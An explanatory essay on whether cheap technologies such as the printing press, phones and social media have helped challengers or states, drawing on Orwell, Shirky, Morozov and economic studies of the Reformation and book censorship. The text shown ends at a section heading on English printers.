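# Have widely available technologies strengthened challengers or states? Printing, encryption, cameras, phones, social media and AI

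## What does it mean for a cheap technology to favour challengers or states?

Political writers have long argued over whether technologies that almost anyone can obtain help the people who hold power or the people who oppose them. They have argued about the printing press, encryption, cheap cameras, mobile phones and social media, and are now arguing about artificial intelligence. George Orwell gave a well-known general answer, based on weapons, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay for the weekly *Tribune* in October 1945. He proposed that weapons that are expensive and hard to make, such as tanks, battleships and bombers, favour despots, while cheap, simple ones, such as muskets and hand-grenades, give ordinary people a chance. His main example was the flintlock musket, which was fairly effective and simple enough for workshops almost anywhere to make. He thought this made the American and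 French revolutions possible. Only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, so he expected the bomb to leave power in fewer hands than before.

Orwell allowed for exceptions to this rule, which researchers have since tested on firearms, explosives and radio. He also said that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". This condition matters because governments usually look for an answer and sometimes find one.

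The rule extends fairly naturally to means of communication. Orwell thought a new weapon or, more broadly, a new "method of fighting" might reverse the drift towards the state if it needed no huge industrial plant. Getting a hundred thousand people into the same square on the same evening is such a method. But he was gloomy about the media of his own day, because governments had used radio to isolate nations from one another, when people had once expected it to bring them together.

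Orwell's rule was about weapons that are cheap to make, but most modern communication tools are only cheap to buy. A musket's owner can fire it without the maker's permission. A phone costs little to own, but it works only through a network that is expensive to build and controlled by a few companies or governments. Such a network is a chokepoint, a part of a system that everyone must use and few control.

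A challenger is any person or group outside power who tries to limit, change or replace those who hold it. Challengers can be democrats, religious reformers, insurgents or would-be autocrats, so the term does not imply approval. The incumbent is the government, ruler or established church that holds authority when the technology spreads.

### How a technology shifts power

In Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei, two economists who studied phones and protest in Africa, distinguish two ways a new device can lead people to protest. One is by giving them information that the official media leave out. The political scientist Larry Diamond (2010), in a work also titled *Liberation Technology*, gives the example of Malaysiakini, an online newspaper that two journalists started in 1999 with about $9,000 of their own money, a tiny fraction of the cost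 of a printed one. By July 2008 it was the most visited news site in Malaysia, where the ruling coalition dominated print and broadcasting.

The other route is coordination. Joining a protest is safer and more useful when many others join, so each person's decision depends on a guess about everyone else's. The media scholar Clay Shirky (2011), in *The Political Power of Social Media*, writes that "shared awareness" helps people coordinate, meaning that each member of a group understands the situation and also understands that the others do. Before the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, corruption in China's building industry was an open secret. After badly built schools collapsed on their pupils, parents circulated evidence of the damage and of their own protests, and everybody came to know that everybody else knew about the corruption. The authorities tolerated press reports at first, but within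 weeks they were arresting protesters.

A technology can also hide challengers or expose officials. Encryption hides challengers' messages by scrambling them so that outsiders cannot read them. A video of Malaysian police making a young woman do squats while naked exposed official abuse and pushed the prime minister to call for an independent inquiry. In Burma in 2007, citizens smuggled out pictures of the army's crackdown on protesting monks. Diamond thinks the publicity may have saved many lives by restraining the soldiers, though nobody can know what the army would have done without it.

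Governments can use the same tools to watch, persuade and punish people. Watching used to be expensive. In *The Net Delusion* (2011), the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov quotes a KGB officer on what it took to bug one flat. Three teams took part. About six people in soft shoes moved the furniture, cut the wallpaper, drilled a hole for the microphone and glued the paper back, and an artist then airbrushed the spot. Even the KGB could do this only for important targets. When people conduct their politics in writing, on devices that keep records, watching each additional person costs much less.

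Persuasion has become cheap too. Diamond reports that China paid a quarter of a million people to post favourable comments online. Fear of punishment can achieve much of what punishment itself does. Activists who do not know how much the police can see may censor themselves, so Morozov points out that governments have good reason to exaggerate their surveillance abilities.

An invented example shows how one phone can do several of these jobs. Ana, a student, believes that the mayor has rigged an election. She sends her evidence to a group of 300 people, with a time and a place to meet. The message informs them, and because they can all see who else received it, each can judge whether others are likely to come. Her app encrypts the text, so the phone company cannot read it. At the square she films an officer beating a man and posts the clip online within minutes.

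But all afternoon her phone has been signalling to the nearest mast, so the phone company holds metadata, which records who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. The police demand a list of every phone in the square, and the encryption doesn't stop them. Ana's own clip shows them forty faces. By Monday every number on the list has received a warning text, and Ana, whose phone contacted the most people beforehand, is in a cell. Whether the phone helped her side depends on how these effects add up and on whether we judge them on Saturday or on Monday.

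### What counts as a gain, and when

Arguments about technology and power often run together four outcomes that can come apart.

Challengers may use a tool (adoption) without getting people to turn out (mobilisation). In 2008 a group of Colombians used Facebook to help bring out huge crowds against the FARC, a guerrilla army. *How dictators watch us on the web* (Morozov, 2009) reports that the same group used the same methods the next year against Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. The group hoped for 50 million people worldwide and got a few thousand.

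Challengers can mobilise many people and still gain nothing. After Iran's disputed presidential election of June 2009, some demonstrations apparently drew two to three million people, but the government used force to stay in power.

A concession is a change that the incumbent makes under pressure while staying in office. Two examples come from China. In March 2003, police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who could not show a residence permit, and he died in custody after a beating. A newspaper exposed the killing, websites spread the story, and people petitioned online against the rules that let police lock up rural migrants. By June the government had announced that it would close all its migrant detention centres, of which there were more than 800. Four years later, a flood of text messages in Xiamen led officials to suspend work on a chemical plant. The Communist Party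 remained in charge throughout, but Diamond counts both episodes as real gains.

The final and rarest outcome is a lasting change in who rules. In January 2001 Filipinos sent close to seven million text messages in a week, over a million people gathered in Manila, and President Joseph Estrada fell within four days. But a leader's fall may not bring lasting change. The successor may govern in the same way, or the old guard may return. Only statistics on many movements can show how often a change of rulers lasts.

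Timing complicates all four, because a technology can seem to favour challengers at first and the state later. Morozov describes how, after the failed protests of 2006 in Minsk, young Belarusians used the blogging service LiveJournal to arrange flash mobs, brief gatherings where they did things as harmless as eating ice cream together. Police arrested some of them, photographs of the arrests spread abroad, and Western admirers took the episode as proof of what networked dissent could do. Then the police began reading the LiveJournal page and arriving before the protesters. They took their own photographs and matched them with those that participants had posted, and the security service questioned the people it recognised or threatened them with suspension from university. Soon only the most committed activists came.

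The Sun Zhigang case had a similar aftermath. Officials jailed the editor whose paper broke the story, and he lost his job. In 2009 the authorities arrested the editor's lawyer and shut down the lawyer's organisation. But the migrant detention centres had already closed, so when a government adapts, it does not always undo what challengers won before.

### The argument over "liberation technology"

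Diamond defined liberation technology as any information and communication technology that "can expand political, social, and economic freedom", which in 2010 meant mainly computers, the internet and mobile phones. He was cautious about their effects, recalling that the printing press had also helped to build centralised states and had prompted censorship, and that the Victorians had greeted the telegraph as an instrument of peace. He expected political organisation and strategy, along with deeper social and economic forces, to decide who prevailed. He was more confident about Iran, where he thought the internet was creating the awareness and organising capacity "that will eventually bring down autocracy". Diamond (2019) was much more pessimistic in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, where he warned of a "postmodern totalitarianism" and pointed to China's growing digital surveillance projects.

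Shirky argued that social media matter mostly because they let citizens talk to one another, and that the political results take years or decades to arrive. He calls the mechanism the conservative dilemma. A state that once had a monopoly on public speech must now answer for the gaps between its account of events and the public's. It can censor or issue propaganda, but both burden it more than having no public critics did. And if it blocks tools that people use mainly for fun or business, it angers citizens who had no interest in politics. Bahrain's government banned Google Earth after a map of the royal family's land seizures began to circulate on it. The ban drew far more attention to the map, and the government lifted it after four days. Shirky also acknowledged failures, including those in Belarus, Iran and Thailand.

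Morozov had worked on Western-funded internet projects in the former Soviet Union from 2006 to 2008 and quit because he feared they sometimes hurt the people they were meant to help. He agreed with the optimists that dissidents get cheaper and safer ways to communicate, that cameras make bloody crackdowns riskier, and that a student who sees all her friends protesting may well join them. But he argued that states gain too. A state that gets into one inbox can identify everyone who wrote to it. Smearing a critic through paid commentators can work better than censoring the critic. Free entertainment keeps many people away from politics. He added that power lost by a state may go to somebody worse, such as the Russian far-right groups that mapped where ethnic minorities lived.

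*The Net Delusion* criticises judging a tool by its built-in qualities while ignoring the setting in which people use it. A review by the Internet Governance Project objected when the book's publicity claimed that dictators are the internet's biggest winners, because the book does not say that.

Shirky and Morozov argued directly in the magazine *Prospect*, and the exchange narrowed their disagreement. In *The net advantage*, Shirky admitted that he had described how citizens coordinate but neglected how governments retaliate: "I stand corrected." He still expected new media to give uprisings a net advantage in some cases, partly because a frightened government that cuts off phones damages an economy that depends on them. Morozov answered that governments in Belarus, China and Moldova were switching off coverage only where a rally was due, at almost no economic cost. Morozov seems right on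 this point, and Shirky later limited his claim to shutdowns that cover large areas or last a long time.

Shirky and Morozov were partly addressing different questions about Iran. Shirky was impressed by mobilisation, the growth of scattered discontent into a movement, while Morozov looked at who ruled and how, and saw a government that had survived and grown harsher. Both could be right. Shirky's claim was also about decades, so it is difficult to test and hard to refute with six months of events. Tucker, Theocharis and colleagues (2017), in *From Liberation to Turmoil*, accepted part of each view. They argued that social media give a voice to people whom the traditional media shut out, but that the platforms are inherently neither democratic nor undemocratic.

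### Telling cause from coincidence

Neither side had much data. *Blogs and Bullets*, a 2010 report from the United States Institute of Peace, warned that scholars and policymakers knew very little about whether new media affected political conflict, and that press accounts rested on anecdotes. The existing statistical studies had conflicting results. Meier (2011), in *From Evidence to Model*, reviewed seven studies that compared countries. Two of them, both by Jacob Groshek, covered 1994 to 2003. One found that the spread of the internet predicted more democratic government, and the other found no effect.

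Simply comparing places with more and fewer phones is misleading because those places differ in other ways. Manacorda and Tesei explain in Microeconomic Insights that prosperity can speed up the spread of phones and also calm protest, which would hide a real effect of phones on protest. Cities tend to get coverage early and to have more protests anyway, which would make phones seem to increase protest even if they didn't. Later researchers have relied heavily on two methods to avoid this problem.

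An instrumental variable is a factor that changes access to a technology but should not affect the outcome in any other way. Manacorda and Tesei used lightning. Storms damage phone equipment, so areas with more strikes gained coverage more slowly, and lightning does not give people a grievance against the government. They also checked that lightning was unrelated to protest where mobile phones were not yet available.

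Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in places that got a technology with the change in places that did not. The Royal Economic Society's *Internet and political outcomes* (2026), an account of a lecture by the economist Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, gives an example. After the Panama Papers leak exposed the finances of politicians around the world, attitudes to corruption shifted more in areas with mobile broadband than in areas of the same countries without it. The comparison is sound only if attitudes in the two sets of areas would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

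The size of an effect can also mislead. According to the same lecture, sitting members of the US Congress had an electoral advantage of around 11 percentage points before mobile broadband spread, and it has since dropped to about three. That is a fall of eight percentage points, or about 73 percent of the original advantage.

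## Did the printing press weaken established authority during the Reformation?

The printing press is the oldest of these technologies, so its political effects have had the longest time to appear. In 1517 the Catholic Church was the established authority across western and central Europe. It had almost no rivals in religious teaching, owned great wealth and gave its clergy special privileges. Its challengers were reformers such as Martin Luther, who taught in the small Saxon town of Wittenberg, and Huldrych Zwingli, who preached in Zürich. By 1600 many cities and several whole countries had left the Church. Historians have long disagreed about how far printing explains this. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the early book, thought the press had mattered a great deal, but they called the idea that the Reformation was its product a "ridiculous thesis".

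### How books multiplied and became cheaper

Johannes Gutenberg invented printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and his Bible was on sale by 1455. For about a decade, only he and his assistants printed this way, because few people knew which mixture of metals made good type. Then his apprentices and partners set up presses in other cities. By 1480, more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries had presses (Zhao 2023, *Rethinking "Distance From"*). By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had one. By then, printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years.

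Printing made copying cheaper because a press could set the type once and use it many times. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) gives an example from the 1480s, when a good scribe could charge one florin to copy 20 pages. One press spent three florins setting each 20 pages of Plato in type, then printed almost a thousand copies. It still had to buy paper, but the typesetting cost only about 0.003 florins per copy of those 20 pages.

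In an article for the LSE Business Review, the same two economists report that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century after Gutenberg. At that rate, a book that cost 100 coins at the start would cost about 9 a hundred years later. Some of the fall came from changes in the books themselves. After adjusting for content, formatting, illustrations and coloured inks, the economists put the fall at 1.7% a year, which would still bring the price down to about 18 coins.

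Books became cheap, but presses were still expensive. In the mid-1500s a full set of equipment cost as much as a skilled worker earned in four to ten years, whereas almost any workshop could make Orwell's musket. As with the musket, though, no single authority controlled the supply. The guilds that governed other crafts had no hold over printing, and rulers at first regulated it lightly. Political power in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered most of central Europe, was also divided among princes, bishops and 65 largely self-governing cities, so a printer who was unwelcome in one territory could move to another.

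Luther's ideas spread quickly through this network. He circulated his Ninety-five Theses, an attack on Church abuses, at the end of October 1517, and by the end of the year printers in five cities, including distant Basel, had published his writings. Thirty of his publications sold over 300,000 copies by 1520, and printers kept producing his works after the Empire banned them in 1521. Zhao cites an estimate that printers produced some ten million copies of pamphlets between 1518 and 1530. Pamphlets were short, cheap and easy to hide. Because books were heavy and easily ruined by damp, and no copyright law prevented copying, printers usually reprinted a popular text locally instead of importing it. Zhao tracked Luther's pamphlets from city to city and found that titles appeared, on average, only about a month later in cities more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg than in closer ones.

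Most people could not read the pamphlets. Perhaps 5 to 10 percent of townspeople were literate, and at most 30 percent in the most sophisticated towns. But people read pamphlets aloud in inns and workshops, and pedlars sold printed pictures mocking the pope. Luther addressed one pamphlet to "all who read or hear this little book". The historian Robert Scribner argued that the new ideas spread mainly by word of mouth. Print still had a role. Dittmar and Seabold describe a common sequence in which pamphlets first persuaded clergy and educated laymen, who then persuaded everyone else from the pulpit. Where the reformers won over a city, the priests generally lost their old privileges, and the city confiscated or destroyed the Church's property.

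### Did cities with presses turn Protestant more often?

The reformers might have won the same cities by preaching alone. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin tested this by comparing cities with and without an early press. His 2012 draft of the study describes the data on 756 cities in western and central Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500.

Rubin found that cities with a printing press by 1500 were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600, after adjusting for size, bishops, universities, political status and location. Without those adjustments, cities with an early press were less likely to be Protestant, at about 30% compared with 35% of those without one. This is because printers went where they could sell books, which meant large cities, university towns and the seats of bishops. The Church was one of their biggest early customers, and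 bishops' cities tended to stay Catholic. Cologne, the leading printing city of the 1480s, never converted.

Such adjustments work only for recorded differences. Nobody knows how many people in each city could read before printing arrived, and literacy could have both attracted printers and affected how the city received Luther. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Gutenberg's former associates spread printing outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press. Being near Mainz should not otherwise have made a city more likely to turn Protestant.

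The first stage of the calculation uses a city's distance from Mainz and its other characteristics to predict whether it had a press. A city twice as far from Mainz as an otherwise similar one was about 13 percentage points less likely to have a press. The second stage tests whether cities with a higher predicted chance of having a press became Protestant more often. The prediction doesn't use the unrecorded reasons why printers preferred some cities, so those reasons should no longer distort the result.

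In the published version, Rubin estimates that an early press raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. For example, a city with a 30% chance without a press would have had at least a 59% chance with one.

Earlier drafts gave figures from 19 to 57 points, mainly because they measured different things. In January 2011 Rubin found that having a press made a city in the Holy Roman Empire 19 points more likely to be Protestant by 1560, with a much weaker effect across Europe as a whole. In June Rubin counted any city in the Empire within ten miles of a press as having one, moved the date to 1600, and got 57 points. The 2012 draft counted only presses inside the city and covered every region of Europe where some cities converted and others did not. The estimated effect was 52 points by 1530, 44 by 1560 and 29 by 1600.

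The decline over the century makes historical sense because more cities acquired presses, the Catholic Church fought back, and rulers increasingly decided which religion cities followed. In Austria, for example, many cities turned Protestant and then returned to Catholicism. The estimate for 1600 is also less certain than the others. When Rubin tried a different statistical model, the effect for that year became negative but was not distinguishable from zero. The evidence is therefore stronger that presses helped start the Reformation than that they helped it last.

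### Was distance from Mainz a fair test?

Using distance from Mainz to estimate printing's effect could give a wrong answer for two reasons. Distance might not have affected which cities got presses, or it might be linked to religion in some way other than through printing. For example, if cities near Mainz happened to have rulers who disliked the pope, those cities would have turned Protestant more often even without presses, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to printing.

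Rubin guarded against this partly by allowing for each city's distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, because reformers based there converted many of the places around them. Rubin also found that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself or was growing quickly. These checks are reassuring, but they can't account for every possible influence, such as the private opinions of princes.

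Zhao doubts that distance from Mainz mattered at all. If over 120 cities had presses by 1480, a city that wanted one in 1500 could surely have found a printer, however far away it was. The apparent link might arise because neighbouring places resemble one another. When religion and printing both vary by region, distance from almost any point will seem to predict them.

Other economists have used distance from Wittenberg in the same way to explain the spread of Protestantism. Zhao demonstrated the problem by replacing it with distance from each of 25 other places, and 24 of these distances also appeared to predict which cities turned Protestant. The 24 places included an arbitrary spot in the Black Forest and Karl Marx's birthplace. Being close to Rome, the seat of the pope, appeared to make a city more likely to turn Protestant, with an effect more than three times as large as that of being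 close to Wittenberg.

Zhao found a similar problem in a simulation. He made up maps in which one location determined the outcome everywhere, then tested the effect of distance from a second, irrelevant location. That distance was statistically significant about 94% of the time. Real maps are messier, and *Printing and Protestants* adjusts for region and much else, so false positives should be less common there. Still, the criticism is serious enough that the 29-point estimate should not be treated as precise.

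A later study, *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021), used public mechanical clocks to study the press's effect, because building a clock took many of the same skills as running a press. Towns with clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and the study again found that presses encouraged Protestantism. This approach also has a weakness, since a town full of skilled craftsmen might have welcomed Luther for other reasons, though the study found that the clocks' effect on religion came mostly through the press.

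All these studies compare cities with one another, so even a perfect instrumental variable couldn't show whether the Reformation would have succeeded in a Europe without presses. People in a town without a press could still hear pamphlets from the next town read aloud, and the speed at which Luther's work travelled suggests that many did. The comparison therefore misses any effect that printing had on all cities at once.

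### Why it mattered how many printers a city had

Dittmar and Seabold thought that competition between a city's printers mattered, not only whether the city had a press. About 40% of printing cities had only one firm, and where there were several, they often agreed not to compete. City councils, which were hostile to reform at first, were valuable customers for proclamations and official forms. A printer with the council's business therefore had good reason not to print Luther's work, while a rival without it had less to lose and needed something to sell.

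Printers' religious beliefs seem to have mattered less than sales in deciding what they printed. In Strasbourg, all five major firms, including one run by a committed Catholic, printed Protestant works. Another printer, Johann Schott, had a bestseller with one of Luther's books in 1520 and published the pope's condemnation of Luther a few weeks later.

To measure this across Germany, Dittmar and Seabold needed to know which publications were Protestant. The main catalogue of early books does not record this, so they used the titles, which in the sixteenth century were long and informative. One of Luther's described the work as a defence of his faith "agaynst the pope and the gates of hell". They began with 459 authors whose religion was known and used a statistical program to identify the words and phrases each side used. "Sermon on the" pointed to a Protestant and "sacrament of the altar"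 to a Catholic. The program then classified the remaining authors. It correctly classified 86% of the authors whose religion was known, and did about as well on authors left out of its training.

Cities with many printers may have been unusual in other ways. A lively, argumentative city might attract both printers and heretics. So the two economists looked at changes in competition caused by the deaths of printers, which had nothing to do with a city's opinions. A master printer's skills and contacts were hard to replace, and his death often broke up the local cartel. Newcomers then entered the market. In 1480, for example, the two largest printers in Venice formed a syndicate with several smaller ones, but both men died within a year and the syndicate dissolved.

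Dittmar and Seabold counted printers' deaths between 1508 and 1517, before anyone could have foreseen the Reformation. Across 191 German-speaking cities, each death was associated with about one extra printing firm. Each extra firm raised the chance that a city would become a substantial producer of Protestant works by 13 to 18 percentage points, depending on how many works counted as substantial. The method assumes that the timing of a death was random and that it affected what a city printed only by letting in competitors. Both assumptions seem more plausible than the equivalent assumptions about a city's distance from Mainz.

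Competition also made books cheaper. One additional firm cut local book prices by an estimated 25%, according to the LSE article. Lower prices let more people afford books and pushed printers to stand out by offering something new, which after 1517 often meant religious controversy.

There is weaker evidence that competition between printers favoured the challengers in particular. In simple comparisons, cities with more printers produced more Protestant works but not clearly more Catholic ones. In the estimate based on printers' deaths, an extra firm added about 134 Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554, but also about 56 Catholic ones. Dittmar and Seabold accept that they cannot consistently rule out equal effects on the two sides. Even equal effects would probably have hurt the Church more, because it had more to lose from open argument.

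The studies looked beyond adoption, such as the printing of pamphlets, to changes in who held authority. Starting in the 1520s, many German cities passed Reformation laws, which reorganised worship, set up public schools and expanded public services. Dittmar and Seabold found that cities which printed more Protestant works between 1518 and 1521 were more likely to pass such a law by 1554. Cities with output one standard deviation higher were roughly six to nine percentage points more likely to do so. The link held among cities in the same small area, so the regional prince's preferences are less likely to explain it. This difference is much smaller than the 29 points for having a press, but the two figures measure different things.

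In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg gave Protestant territories legal recognition, and the religious map it fixed survived for several centuries. The Church had permanently lost authority over much of Germany, though much of that authority passed to princes and city councils rather than to ordinary believers.

### The Hussites, who had no press

The Bohemian priest Jan Hus attacked corruption in the Church a century before Luther did. He died at the stake in Constance in 1415, about 35 years before Gutenberg began printing. In the June 2011 draft, Rubin cites Hus, John Wycliffe in England and other condemned reformers as evidence that the press mattered. They had complaints similar to Luther's, but the Church was able to suppress them, and one obvious difference is that they could not print.

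But the press was not the only difference between Luther's situation and Hus's. Rubin points out that in Luther's time the Ottoman Empire was threatening central Europe, which encouraged the pope and the emperor to make concessions to the reformers. Luther also had a powerful protector in Friedrich of Saxony. Pope Leo X wanted Friedrich's help in blocking the election of Charles V as emperor, so the Church held back at first. After Charles won and the case against Luther reopened, Friedrich staged a kidnapping to save him from a likely death sentence. If Friedrich had handed him over, Luther might have been executed as Hus was, even with his many pamphlets in circulation.

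The Church did not wholly suppress the Hussites either. After the execution, Hus's followers in Bohemia defeated several crusades, and in 1436 they won the right to take communion in both bread and wine, which the Church normally denied to laypeople. So a movement without a press could defy the Church and extract a lasting concession. But the Hussites did not win over cities across half of Europe within a generation, as the Reformation did. This fits the city data, in which presses seem to have mattered most while the Reformation was spreading, and armies and rulers had more to do with where it survived.

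## How did rulers and churches use and restrict print?

In *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018) traced how much of the Catholic Church's wealth and staff in Germany passed to the princes along with its authority.

### Who gained when the Church lost

Before 1517, a prince wanted his subjects to believe that God approved of his rule, and only the Church could give this religious endorsement. In return, it received land, tax exemptions and a share of political power. In Württemberg, it controlled about a third of the farmland. Protestant preachers could also endorse a prince, and they were willing to accept less in return because they needed his protection.

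Monasteries held most of the Church's income-producing property, so Cantoni and colleagues collected records of 3,094 of them. By 1600, the number of monasteries had fallen by more than two-thirds around towns whose lords turned Protestant, and by much less where the lords stayed Catholic. Protestant theologians at first wanted the money to pay for pastors, schools and poor relief, and in Luther's Saxony some of it did support orphans and the poor. But the rulers of Pomerania and Württemberg rejected an agreement that would have reserved the land for the new churches, and the alliance of Protestant princes never adopted it. In 16 of 18 Protestant territories, the lord gained substantially. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned a monastery into his summer residence. The ruler of Hesse took 40% of the monastic wealth there, and by 1565 it supplied a seventh of his state's revenue.

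Educated people moved in the same direction. Before the Reformation, about 57% of university graduates whose careers are known took a first job in the Church. After 1520, graduates of universities that became Protestant were about 12 percentage points less likely to do so, relative to graduates of universities that stayed Catholic. They also became about five points more likely to take an administrative job, from a base of around 10%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. By the end of the century, Protestant towns were starting nearly twice as many secular buildings as churches. Much of the growth in secular construction was in palaces and administrative buildings.

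These comparisons measure the effects of the Reformation, which can be attributed to the press only to the extent that it helped cause the Reformation. The evidence on careers and monasteries is also cleaner than the evidence on buildings, because the future Protestant territories were already putting up somewhat more secular buildings before 1510. Still, it is clear enough that the reformers weakened the church and strengthened princes. In Hesse, for example, the prince in 1565 was richer than the prince two generations earlier, and fewer churchmen were in a position to resist him.

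### The indexes of forbidden books

The Church was one of the printers' best early customers, but it soon tried to control what they printed for others. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV authorised the rector of the University of Cologne to punish anyone who printed or sold heretical books. Such measures were scattered and usually concerned particular works or authors.

From the 1540s Catholic authorities issued indexes, which were more systematic lists of forbidden authors and books. The University of Paris published one in 1544, Louvain followed in 1546 and Venice in 1549, and the pope issued the first Roman index in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the Catholic faith.

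Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, tested whether the lists worked by combining two catalogues. From one they took 2,118 authors whom the sixteenth-century indexes had condemned. The other recorded almost 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650, about 96,000 of them by the condemned authors. Matching individual titles across languages was impractical, so they counted every work by a listed author as forbidden. This was roughly right, since the indexes banned the complete works of about 65% of these authors.

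They then used difference-in-differences. For each author, city and decade, they recorded whether anyone had printed that author's work. To study the Paris index, they compared how printing changed after 1544 for listed and unlisted authors in cities within 500 kilometres of Paris. Printing of the two groups' work had followed similar trends before the index appeared.

Before 1544, printers in a given city had a 2.3% chance of publishing a given author on the Paris list in a given decade. Afterwards, that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to other authors, or about 65%. Becker and colleagues describe this as a fall of more than two-thirds in the number of books, which slightly overstates the drop and confuses the chance of publication with the number of books. They estimate an even larger fall in the number of editions, but that estimate is much less certain.

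The Spanish index made almost no difference, probably because there was little left to suppress. The Spanish Inquisition had been prosecuting heretics since 1478, and printers in Spain never published more than one of the ten leading Protestant authors in any five-year period. The later indexes, from Rome (1559) and Parma (1580), did not reduce the printing of banned Protestants relative to other Protestants, but they did reduce the printing of other dissenters. By then the Church could not undo the Reformation, but it may have made another one less likely.

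### Why censorship worked, and where it leaked

The Church had no police force that covered Europe, and many authors and printers of forbidden books escaped punishment. But the high cost of presses probably helped the censors, because they could watch a few printers and booksellers and ignore the readers. In Venice, officials inspected books at the customs house, in shops and in storehouses, burned the banned ones, and fined anyone in the trade who held them. Most printers could also comply easily by printing other authors. They could check a published list to see whom to avoid, so a censor did not have to read each manuscript.

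Some printers may have complied out of religious conviction. Becker and colleagues used the number of nearby places named after saints as a proxy for a city's piety in the sixteenth century. After the Paris index, the printing of forbidden authors fell by 2.0 percentage points in cities with many such places nearby and by 0.9 points in the rest. Compliance also tended to be stronger close to the city that issued an index. In *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022), Becker and colleagues suggest that distant printers either knew less about the list or had less to fear from it, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

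Borders were the main weakness of censorship. The Paris theologians could not enforce their rules in Lyon or Montpellier, so printers there took business from Paris, as did printers in Holland. After the Roman index of 1564, editions of Luther were printed on average about 75 kilometres further north than before. The 2021 study concludes that an index worked only where its issuer had political authority, but its estimates are less clear-cut. After the Venetian index, the chance of publication fell by 3.0 points in cities under Venetian rule and by 1.2 points outside it. After the Munich index, it fell by 1.2 points inside Bavaria, with no clear effect elsewhere.

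Obeying bans on books may have harmed Catholic cities. Becker and colleagues took 3,670 people from a German biographical dictionary and used their places of death as a guide to where they had worked. Among cities with the same total output of books, those that printed more forbidden ones attracted more of these people. The effect was small, at roughly one additional notable immigrant for every 800 forbidden editions, and it appeared in Catholic cities but not Protestant ones. Cities that defied the indexes of forbidden books also grew 11 to 12% more by 1600.

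This evidence is weaker than the evidence on printing, because a lively city might attract both thinkers and forbidden books. In the 2021 draft, the formula behind the growth result subtracts a city's later share of forbidden books from its earlier share, so a high score would mean that the city had obeyed the ban. This may be a misprint, but if the economists calculated the score that way, the result would mean the opposite of what they report.

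### Guns and presses in the Ottoman Empire

Catholic rulers restricted authors but let presses operate. The Ottoman sultans, according to the usual account, barred their Muslim subjects from printing at all. Nobody in Istanbul had official permission to print Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic letters, until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. But the dynasty adopted guns within decades of encountering them in the 1380s. By the mid-sixteenth century, most of the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried firearms.

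Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010) that this contrast rules out a general Ottoman dislike of new technology. In their model, a ruler's revenue is the country's output multiplied by the share he collects. That share depends partly on his legitimacy, because people who accept a ruler's right to tax them are cheaper to tax. The ruler welcomes a technology that raises output unless it reduces his share so much that his revenue falls.

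In a hypothetical example, output is 100 and the sultan collects 20% of it, or 20. Guns raise output to 110 through conquest and also make his tax collectors more formidable, so his share rises to 22% and his revenue to 24.2. Presses also raise output to 110, but they weaken the clergy who tell people to obey him. If his share drops to 17%, he collects only 18.7, so he bans the press even though it would make the country richer. If only some uses of the press weaken the clergy, he can do better by allowing the others.

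The history fits this fairly well. Soldiers collected many Ottoman taxes. The clergy gave the Friday sermon in the sultan's name, and he appointed their chief jurist. In the sixteenth century one chief jurist, Ebu's-su'ud, ruled that the tithe, nominally a tenth of the crop, could lawfully be as much as half. The clergy's authority rested on teaching by word of mouth. A student read a text aloud to a teacher, who decided whether he understood it well enough to pass it on. Cheap books would have let people learn without a teacher.

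European rulers had less to lose from printing. Universities had broken the Church's monopoly on producing books by the thirteenth century, and kings and cities had found other grounds for their authority. A European ruler who banned printing would also have lost his printers to a neighbour. Ottoman rulers, too, had less to lose by the eighteenth century. A few families dominated the top religious posts, the clergy had lost respect locally, and the sultan relied more on provincial notables to raise taxes and keep order. In 1726 the government allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert from Transylvania, to print in Turkish. It barred him from printing on religious subjects and appointed scholars to check the texts.

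Other historians doubt there was much of a ban. Many books say Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing on pain of death in 1485, but nobody has found the decree. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* traces the story to a French friar who wrote a century later and gave the year as 1483. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* calls the claim unfounded. Jews had a press in Istanbul by 1493, Armenians by 1567 and Greeks by 1627. Sultan Murad III also allowed merchants to sell an Arabic edition of Euclid printed in Rome.

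Istanbul Tarihi attributes the late start of printing in Turkish mainly to weak demand. Few people read Turkish, and copyists could supply those who did. Müteferrika printed 12,500 copies of 17 works between 1729 and 1742. His successors produced one book, a reprint, before the press closed, and the next owner lost money. The clergy did not obviously block printing, since the chief jurist approved the press and former judges later ran it.

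Coşgel and colleagues share the doubts about the 1485 decree but still think printing was severely restricted. The edict that allowed Müteferrika to print said the technology would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again, which suggests that it had been hidden before. His poor sales are also an unfair test of demand, because he could not print religious books, which had sold so well in Europe. This exclusion may also explain why the clergy objected so little.

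The Ottoman Empire most likely did restrict printing, though probably not with the famous death penalty, and the market for books was already small. Lifting the restriction did not create a mass readership. Broadstreet counts only 142 books published in the empire between 1726 and 1838.

### How English printers policed one another

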